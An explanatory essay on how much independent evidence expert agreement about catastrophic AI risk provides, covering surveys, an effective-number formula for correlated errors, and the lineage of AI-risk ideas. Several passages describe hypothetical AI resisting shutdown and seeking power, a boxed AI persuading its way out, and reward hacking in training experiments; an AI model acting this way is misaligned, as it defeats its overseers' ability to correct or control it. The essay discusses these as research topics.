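# Shared intellectual ancestry in the AI risk debate and how many independent opinions it leaves

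## What agreement about AI risk is at issue, and what is a shared source?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Much of the literature calls it existential risk. Many researchers think it is serious enough to deserve high priority now. Many others think that it is remote, that the idea is confused, or that it distracts from harms AI already does. Both camps often cite the number of experts who agree with them. These counts are some evidence, since people who know a technology have some chance of being right about it, but how much depends on how the experts formed their opinions. If a hundred experts took their view from the same few writers, teachers, employers or funders, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions would be.

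### The head counts people cite

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its list of signatures is the best-known count of people who agree about AI risk. Hundreds signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody recorded how many people read the statement and declined, so the share who signed is unknown. Signing also didn't commit anyone to a probability or a reason, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign the same statement as someone who puts it at 50%.

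Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, started from a defined population instead. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran their survey, which appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) in 2025. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and offered them $50 to take part. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. About half of the respondents gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The rest got one of two narrower versions of the question, limited either to the next hundred years or to catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI.

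The median answer was 5% for two of the wordings and 10% for the one about control. The higher figure is odd because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Each respondent got a wording at random, so the gap probably reflects the phrasing or luck more than differences between the respondents.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team invited 19,874 authors, 2,052 replied (10%), and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Opinion changed less than the doubling suggests, because medians in these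 surveys land on round numbers and jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half the respondents say 10% or more. Across the three wordings together, the share who said 10% or more rose from a little under 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

The survey figure is also repeated in public debate. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI with current methods, gives the researchers' median view as roughly a "10% chance that this technology kills us all", though the survey question covered disempowerment as well as death. In the same autumn, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. A casual reader could easily take the two figures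 as confirming each other, although Hubinger's is one person's estimate for the next decade and the survey's is a median with no time limit.

A third count points the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey for the British programme Responsible AI UK. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on a preprint archive to take part without payment, and it analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

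### Why the same profession gives such different answers

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put 5% on extinction and still name misinformation as the chief worry, since misinformation is already here. Respondents asked for the probability of extinction have to give a number even if they rarely think about the subject, while those allowed to name only one worry have to leave out the rest. The AI Impacts data show the same ordering under a different question format. When Grace and colleagues had respondents rate eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a powerful AI with wrongly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked only seventh.

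The 3.4% figure also depends on how the UCL team categorised answers. O'Donovan and colleagues coded worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. An answer could have up to three codes, so these shares can't simply be added, but the group with something like catastrophic risk in mind is larger than 3.4%. Karanam, the survey's primary coder, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% figure gives an incomplete picture.

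Someone who sincerely gives extinction a one-in-ten chance might be expected to worry about it more than about deepfakes. Either many researchers don't base their worries on their probability estimates, or those estimates are less firmly held than they appear.

Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks over three rounds and gave 18 of 24 a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

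### Who asked, and who paid

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts survey. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and backed work on AI risk early. Effective altruism overlaps with the rationalist community, which grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong. It also overlaps with longtermism, the ethical view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal. On this view, extinction is terrible partly because it would prevent all later generations. People can identify with one of these without accepting the others.

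In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers complain that this background shaped the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will one day exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify a mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI and ethics.

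Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI-driven extinction, and that beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than outsiders think. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any funder. Much of the money went to respondents, to keep the sample from filling up with enthusiasts. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%.

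This answers the charge that the team bent its results for money. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, whose complaint doesn't depend on a corrupt motive. A team that already regards extinction as a serious possibility will ask about it, and in its own terms. The wording can change the answers enormously. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. A bigger sample doesn't cancel an error caused by the wording, because the error affects every answer.

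Grace's point about people who had hardly thought about the subject makes it very unlikely that committed believers produced the median. But a respondent who cannot remember thinking about a topic has not worked out 5% from the arguments. The number is an impression, which can come from shared headlines and conversation. The headlines of 2023 cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016.

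The UCL survey deserves the same scrutiny. British public research funders provided most of its money, and its authors work in science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. They started from the view that AI safety research has favoured speculative risks over immediate ones, and they present the 3% as a corrective. Their open question let respondents choose the topic, but the team defined the categories. The two sides also dispute the response rate, which O’Donovan and colleagues give as 7.6% and AI Impacts as 4%. Both figures are defensible, because about 7.6% of those invited started the questionnaire and a little over 4% were included in the analysis.

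### Three groups, and the people outside them

Worried researchers, such as Hubinger and Scher, think catastrophic AI risk is serious enough to deserve high priority now. Unworried practitioners build or study machine learning systems and think the risk is remote, a low priority or a confused idea. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is probably the most prominent of them, and considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. AI ethics and critical scholars study present harms, power and inequality in AI, often with methods from social science and the humanities. Many of them publish at the conferences that Mitchell found missing from the AI Impacts list.

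The labels fit some people badly. TVW quotes LeCun, an unworried practitioner, as saying that the biggest danger is capture and centralised control of AI, which is a critical scholar's worry. Van Erven works on machine learning, but he argues, as ethicists often do, that talk of extinction draws attention away from urgent present problems.

Many researchers don't fit into any camp, and a count that assigns them to one records agreement that they never expressed. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 48% of the respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence to turn out well on balance still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those asked, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes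 a small online poll from October 2026. Nearly half of its 103 researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while almost two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, in which one group answered that too little is known to give any figure.

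### Four ways to share a source

Suppose ten newspapers print the same agency report about a collapsed bridge. Someone who reads all ten learns only what the agency's reporter saw. If the reporter got the death toll wrong, so did every paper. An eleventh paper that sent its own reporter adds more than the nine reprints did. The story may still be true, but repeating it adds little evidence.

For opinions about AI, a shared source is a text, teacher, institution, employer or funder that shaped the views of several people. The simplest case is a text they have all read. If a hundred people accept a flawed argument from the same book, they will all make the same mistake unless some of them look for the flaw. Grace and colleagues' survey contains a small example. They showed respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, people get exactly what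 they ask for and not what they want. 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. The respondents made their own judgments, but all of them were judging Russell's formulation of the problem.

Language models are an extreme case of opinions with a shared source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts extinction question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. Developers train these models on heavily overlapping text, which probably explains much of the agreement, so it would be strange to count the answers as 241 independent opinions.

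Training works more slowly. A supervisor or a course passes on examples, a vocabulary and a sense of which questions are respectable, and students keep these long after they have forgotten any particular text. In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia consistently expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those with one from North America, which may partly reflect their training. But region is a crude stand-in for training because it also tracks culture and local news.

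An employer or funder influences people's opinions through pay, colleagues and what it lets them see. O’Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Yet Karanam reports that about the same share of people in industry and academia named existential risk, so working for a company seems to be associated with some opinions but not this one. Pressure from an employer or funder can also make people more alarmed. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on filmed interviews with AI laboratory staff, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites suspicion of what she says because the laboratory pays her. Still, laboratory staff may see systems and test results that outsiders do not. If the same result alarms several of them, they share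 evidence rather than just prejudice, but it is still only one result.

Selection can produce agreement without anyone influencing anyone else, when people who already lean one way join a group or stay in it. The same interviews illustrate this. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that conducted them, approached people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to accept. Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented among the twelve people whose interviews it has published. Even if the twelve had reasoned in complete isolation from one another, their agreement would be a poor guide to what laboratory employees think.

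These routes are hard for an outsider to distinguish. In the Nordic poll that Omni describes, the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at one university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. They may have persuaded each other, read the same papers, taken posts where such views were welcome, or reached their conclusions separately. The explanation determines whether a reader should count their answers as three opinions, one, or an effective number in between, meaning the number of fully independent people whose opinions would carry the same weight.

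## How much does a shared source weaken agreement?

The value of one more opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that opinion is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a researcher judges yes-or-no claims and is right 70% of the time. If she says a claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 70 to 30, or about 2.3. A reader multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds, so a reader who started at even odds should now give the claim a probability of 70%.

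A second researcher, also right 70% of the time, then says the same thing. If he worked alone, his agreement also has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and the probability rises to 84.5%. If he copied her, he would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability then stays at 70%, and would stay there even if a hundred more people copied her. The opinions are the same in both cases, but the correct probabilities differ by almost 15 percentage points. Bara (2026) uses this pair of cases in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* to show that nobody can reliably tell copying from independent confirmation by looking at the opinions alone.

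A second researcher's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first researcher is right than when she is wrong. If he repeats her view 80% of the time whether or not it is right, his agreement adds nothing, even though he doesn't always copy her. If he agrees 85% of the time when she is right and 65% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and raises the probability that she is right from 70% to about 75%.

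Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Alvin Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is not always true, and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One exception is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow, because her choice of leader is itself some evidence that the leader is right.

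### The effective number

Most people who share a source neither copy it outright nor ignore it. For people who give numerical estimates, a short formula covers the cases in between:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which ranges from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

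The formula can be derived from a simple model in which each person's estimate is the truth plus an error. Part of the error comes from the shared source and is the same for everybody, and the rest is the person's own. Averaging many estimates tends to cancel the personal errors, since some are too high and others too low, but the shared error stays. Statisticians measure the size of errors by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If each person's error has variance v, and a fraction ρ of that variance comes from the shared source, the average of n estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of k independent estimates has variance v/k. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gets the formula by setting these two variances equal and solving for k.

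Since the shared error never averages out, the effective number can't rise above 1/ρ, however many people join.

| People who agree | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, ten people count as 3.6 independent opinions, a hundred as 4.8 and a thousand as 5.0. Even at a correlation of 0.05, a thousand people count as fewer than twenty.

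*Phantom Evidence* (2026) shows that in a model of this kind, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio is proportional to the effective number. As a rough illustration, take a claim that seems 1% likely, and suppose one person's agreement doubles the odds. Ten independent people who agree would raise the probability to 91%. Ten people with an error correlation of 0.2 would raise it to about 11%, and a thousand such people would raise it to only about 24%.

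Bara credits the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where the problem is that neighbours resemble each other. A pollster who interviews twenty people in one village learns less about the country than one who interviews twenty people in twenty villages. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler analysed the same problem for sources whose estimates have related errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on what such a set can provide "tend to be remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same ceiling of 1/ρ for experts who give probabilities, as the respondents to the AI Impacts survey did.

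Bara also tested what happens when someone ignores the dependence. He had a small language model read short memos about 300 fictional companies and estimate their revenue. The memos were somewhat inaccurate, so all estimates based on the same memo shared its error. He then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, it did so 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range was much narrower and contained the true figure only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, it contained the true figure 93% of the time, so pooling many estimates did no damage when each had its own source.

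### What one outsider adds

Suppose that a hundred people with an error correlation of 0.2 agree, and an equally reliable outsider, whose errors are unrelated to theirs, agrees too. The outsider raises the effective number of independent opinions from 4.8 to 5.8. Another 900 insiders would have raised it by less than 0.2. Even a much less reliable outsider, whose errors had five times the variance, would add 0.2, slightly more than the 900 insiders.

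But the full gain depends on giving the outsider enough weight. In this example, the best weighting gives the outsider about 17% of the total and each insider less than 1%. Weighting all 101 estimates equally raises the effective number only from 4.8 to 4.9. Surveys that count every respondent equally therefore lose most of what a few outsiders could contribute.

The same reasoning applies to choosing whom to ask. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* works out the best mix of several types of forecaster, where people of one type share more of their errors with each other than with the other types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but in a large group the type whose members share the fewest errors should dominate, even if they are individually less accurate.

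### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes numerical estimates, equally reliable people and the same correlation between every pair. Real groups rarely satisfy all three. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that in some cases we can calculate exactly how many independent experts a group of dependent experts is worth, while in others we can only give upper and lower limits.

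A more detailed model of how experts' errors are related can also give worse answers. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, confirm that a further correlated expert usually adds very little, but show that Clemen and Winkler's more general formula gives bizarre results when the experts' errors are almost perfectly correlated. If two forecasters always erred in the same direction, the second by exactly twice as much as the first, then doubling the first forecast and subtracting the second would give the exact truth. That calculation is unreliable for real people, because a tiny mistake about how their errors are related would make the result badly wrong.

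Yes-or-no verdicts need a separate analysis. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers a group whose members all copy a single vote in some fraction of cases and vote independently in the rest. If they copy in 20% of cases and each is right 70% of the time, the majority of a huge group would be right about 94% of the time, because it is almost never wrong when its members vote independently. The formula would understate this, because the error correlation is 0.2 and even a huge group would therefore count as only five independent people, whose majority is right 84% of the time.

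If a thousand people who are each right 70% of the time all agreed, their unanimity would be weak evidence. Independent people would practically never all agree, so they must have been copying, and their verdict would be worth one opinion. A split of 700 to 300 would be almost conclusive evidence for the majority view. I don't expect any real research community to behave this neatly, but a reader should sometimes be more suspicious of perfect agreement than of a large majority.

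Correlation also makes unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in twenty million. With a correlation of 0.2, measured on an underlying scale rather than on the errors themselves, all 14 are wrong on about one in 2,000.

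### Correlated errors and correlated opinions

The most common mistake in using the formula is to enter the correlation between people's opinions instead of the correlation between their errors. Suppose ten people in different parts of a town each look out of the window every morning and record whether it is raining. Their answers are very highly correlated, matching on nearly every day of the year, because all ten can see the weather. But when one of them makes a mistake, the others usually don't. They are close to ten independent witnesses, and using the correlation between their answers would count them as little more than one.

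The same thing happens with numerical estimates. If the right answers to a set of questions have four times the variance of people's errors, the estimates will correlate at 0.8 even when the errors are independent. Using 0.8 in the formula would make ten independent people count as only about 1.2.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found a related problem in a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén. Dellsén argued that agreement among more independent experts is better evidence, other things being equal. He assumes that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. But dependent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all of their extra agreement is on false claims. If the groups are instead equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result reverses. Wright concludes that we can't infer anything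 about the truth from dependence between experts' verdicts unless we also know something about how the experts reason. The effective number avoids this objection only because it starts from the assumption that errors are correlated, which is already a substantial claim about how people go wrong.

A shared error moves everyone's estimate by the same amount and leaves the gaps between estimates unchanged, so it can't be detected from how widely people disagree. Respondents' probabilities of extinction may range from 0% to 90% and still be too high or too low as a group because of something the respondents have in common.

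How similar people's arguments sound is also a poor guide to whether they share a source. Bara imagines three analysts who give different, detailed reasons for expecting a company to default, all taken from one credit-rating report. He also tested a program that grouped written reports by similarity to estimate how many separate sources they drew on. Its average estimate changed by about 1.4 when the reports presented their material differently, but by only 0.04 when the real number of sources changed fourfold.

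Measuring error correlation properly requires questions with known answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two responses was better, then compared the verdicts with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five models each prompted in two ways. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the average error correlation was 0.21, so the effective number of judges was about 3.5, very close to the worked example above.

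Nobody can measure how far people's errors about catastrophic AI risk correlate, because there is no set of past cases in which advanced AI did or didn't cause a catastrophe. Researchers could do this for settled questions, such as short-term forecasts of AI progress. That would be useful, but people who make the same mistakes about next year's benchmarks may not make the same mistakes about extinction.

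### What shared ancestry can and can't tell us

Without a direct measurement, the next best guide is how people came to their opinions. But how much a shared book matters depends on the book. In Bara's model, ρ is high when most of each person's error comes from the source, and low when the source is accurate and most mistakes are the reader's own. Thousands of engineers learned mechanics from the same few textbooks, but few people would see that as a reason to discount their agreement that a bridge is unsafe. The effect of a shared source is harder to judge when readers checked the argument before accepting it, or when the group includes several lineages.

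Hossain and colleagues found that background can be a poor predictor of error correlation. They expected judges built on the same family of models to share more errors than judges from different families. In one dataset they did, but in another they shared slightly fewer. Three leading models from three different companies, each right more than 90% of the time, had an error correlation of 0.56 and an effective number of only 1.4. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. People aren't language models, but the result is a reason for caution about estimating ρ from a list of employers or teachers, or assuming that people with different employers are independent.

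Experts can each think for themselves and still not provide independent opinions. Wright points out that ten identical experts who each decide alone are doing something like checking the same evidence ten times. Researchers with the same training could reach the same wrong conclusion without discussing it.

### Why dependence doesn't refute a view

Dependence lowers the weight of agreement, but it isn't evidence that the shared view is false. A copyist is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. It would count against the claim only if the copyist were more likely to agree when the claim was false, which would put the ratio below 1. Similarly, the formula still counts a group as one person even when ρ is 1, and that person may have excellent reasons.

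Some dependence comes from habits that make people more reliable. Wright describes two experts, Iris and Jill, who hold different parts of the relevant knowledge. Alone, neither can rule out enough alternatives to accept a true hypothesis, but once they explain their reasoning to each other, both can accept it. The exchange makes their verdicts more dependent and also more likely to be right.

A reader who has been counting a thousand people's opinions as independent should still become less confident on learning that they share a source. In the earlier illustration, the reader's confidence falls from near certainty to about 24%, which is still well above the 1% they started from. Going below 1% would take a separate reason, such as a flaw in the original argument or evidence that the person who made it is usually wrong.

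## Did the worry about AI begin with one group of writers or several?

The fear that machines will take control is older than the computer. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would rule people, and urged his readers to destroy them. Several writers passed the idea on between Butler's time and the conferences of the 2010s. Citations are the best evidence of who learned from whom, but they are imperfect. Writers sometimes leave out a colleague whose idea they picked up in conversation, or credit a predecessor whom they read only after having the idea themselves.

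### The early warnings

Turing (1951) said in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He credited this idea to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not say what goals the machines would have.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) also credits Butler but makes a different argument. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought the danger lay in speed and literal-mindedness. A draughts program of the time could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and a machine that works much faster than people may finish the job before anyone sees what is wrong, so we had better be sure that "the purpose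 put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules could win on points at the cost of the country. This part of the argument doesn't require a machine that is cleverer than people, and Wiener drew on folk tales and ghost stories about wishes granted too literally to make it.

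The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good cites three earlier pieces of his own for this idea, the oldest from 1951, and remarks that few people outside science fiction make the point. His reference list includes nothing by Turing, Wiener, Butler or von Neumann.

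Good may not have reached the idea of an intelligence explosion alone. He had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war. His paper also quotes a private remark made in 1946 by the mathematician Max Newman, who was later a regular panellist on the radio programme where Turing gave his talk. The paper doesn't show whether Good worked out the idea himself or it came up in conversation in that circle.

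Good is also an awkward ancestor for worried researchers, because the first sentence of his paper claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he conceded that the value could be negative and that the human race might become redundant. Later readers often know him from only one paragraph, and sometimes from only part of it. Gizmodo quotes his line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but leaves out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

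*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at IBM in June 1959, had already described an intelligence explosion and said that it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Wiener gave the lecture on which his essay is based that December. Neither man mentions the other in his text, and their arguments have little in common, so this is the best early case of two people reaching the worry separately.

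*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) connects these beginnings to the modern debate. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicts that superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 and end the human era. He quotes Good's paragraph, complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences, and credits the word "singularity" to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, and Vinge replies that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards would eventually talk his way out. He names neither Turing nor Wiener. He lists his own 1966 story among the signs that the idea was spreading, so he may have had the idea before he read Good.

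### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In September 1998 the eighteen-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky sent a message to the extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed using technology to overcome human limits. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) opens with a quotation from Vinge. Two years later he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first he wanted to bring about superhuman AI quickly, but over the next few years he came to believe that it would probably be deadly unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Vinge but added much of the case for danger himself. His later technical report on the explosion begins with Good's paragraph.

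Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, belonged to the same mailing list. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is known for its example of a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. The paper cites Vinge and Yudkowsky. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but nothing suggests that Bostrom took the idea from Wiener.

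Yudkowsky and Bostrom are the two most important writers behind the modern argument, and counting them as independent would be a mistake. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) traces many of the ideas that both men later published to the extropians list. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote it, ran the Singularity Institute at the time. The list's members agreed to keep its early years private, so nobody can now establish who said what first.

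### The two central claims

The modern argument rests on two claims. The first is that almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, which doesn't determine what those goals are. Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. If the thesis is true, a highly intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be kind, but it doesn't follow that an unkind one is likely.

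The other claim is that most goals give a machine reasons to seek power and avoid being shut down. Suppose a system's only goal is to keep one warehouse at 18 degrees for the next thousand years. It has reasons to secure its electricity supply, acquire spare parts, and stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't control the temperature while it's off. It doesn't need to hate anyone or value its own life. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom built on it under the name instrumental convergence. But a machine whose goal is quick and easy to achieve gains little from more power, and a machine with a reason to resist shutdown may not be able to.

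Omohundro came from mainstream computer science, but he may not have reached his ideas independently, since he thanks Yudkowsky, Drexler and Shane Legg, among others, for discussing them with him. lukeprog also finds parts of the claim in much earlier work. In 1970 Good warned that a machine could prevent people from switching it off by recommending who should operate it, and a 1977 novel, *The Adolescence of P1*, has a program that gathers resources and fakes its own death.

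Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the idea of an intelligence explosion with both claims and argued that catastrophe was the likely default outcome. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he says two of his aims were to draw attention to the risk and make some progress on the problem. The book made the argument respectable to many people who would never have read a mailing list, and it is probably the most important text in the lineage.

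### Which later arguments depend on them

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes how researchers usually make the argument now. More capable systems will become more agentic, meaning they will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Their goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because many different goals lead to gathering resources. Researchers support this claim about conflict with two kinds of failure seen in training.

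In reward misspecification, developers reward something slightly different from what they want. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but got its reward from hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and although it caught fire and crashed, it scored higher than it could have by finishing the race. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training. Researchers trained a program on a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end.

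These results don't depend on Yudkowsky or Bostrom being right about anything, and a critic can rerun the experiments. They also fill a gap in the orthogonality thesis, because they show how a system could get a bad goal without anyone choosing it. But getting from a boat going round in circles to human extinction still requires a very capable system that resists correction, and the usual reason to expect one is instrumental convergence. Someone persuaded by the experiments has therefore checked one part of the argument but may have taken the rest from earlier writers.

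Other worries, including Wiener's about speed, don't depend on either claim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also list bioterrorism, cyberterrorism, state surveillance and autonomous warfare among the catastrophic risks that researchers discuss. In most of these, people use an obedient machine to do harm. A biologist who fears that AI will help someone make a pathogen can reject both claims, and anyone counting worried researchers should not class her as a follower of Bostrom just because she is about as alarmed as he is.

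### Legg and Russell

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was certainly in contact with this lineage, but it is unclear whether he got his worry about AI from it. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), proposed a mathematical measure of machine intelligence based on the work of his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, and ended by warning that superintelligent machines could be dangerous and that it would be prudent to prepare. Legg has said that a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded him in about 2001 that human-level AI could arrive within decades. He had also worked for Ben Goertzel, another participant in the extropians discussions, and the thesis won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch.

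Stuart Russell's case matters more, because he was an established Berkeley professor and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard AI textbook. The first edition, from 1995, already included the question of what would happen if AI research succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell says that he first aired his concerns publicly in a 2013 talk at a London art gallery, where he named the arrival of superintelligent AI as a candidate for the biggest event in humanity's future. He often states the problem in Wiener's words about the purpose put into the machine, so he draws on an older source that Vinge had ignored. He also drew on his own expertise, concluding that the mistake was AI researchers' long-standing practice of building systems to pursue a fixed objective that someone else supplied.

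Russell didn't reach this view without the others, though. The textbook's third edition (2010) discusses Yudkowsky's proposals for friendly AI and Omohundro's suggestion that even a chess program could become dangerous. Either co-author may have written that passage, but Russell put his name to it three years before his talk. He is best described as an expert who encountered the argument, found it convincing, and restated it with his own diagnosis. His opinion adds more than a student's would, but it isn't an independent discovery.

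| Author and date | Main idea | Sources the author credits | Reached alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Thinking machines will outstrip people and take control | Butler | No, for the idea of a takeover |
| Good, 1959 and 1965 | Intelligence explosion | His own papers, science fiction | Cannot be placed |
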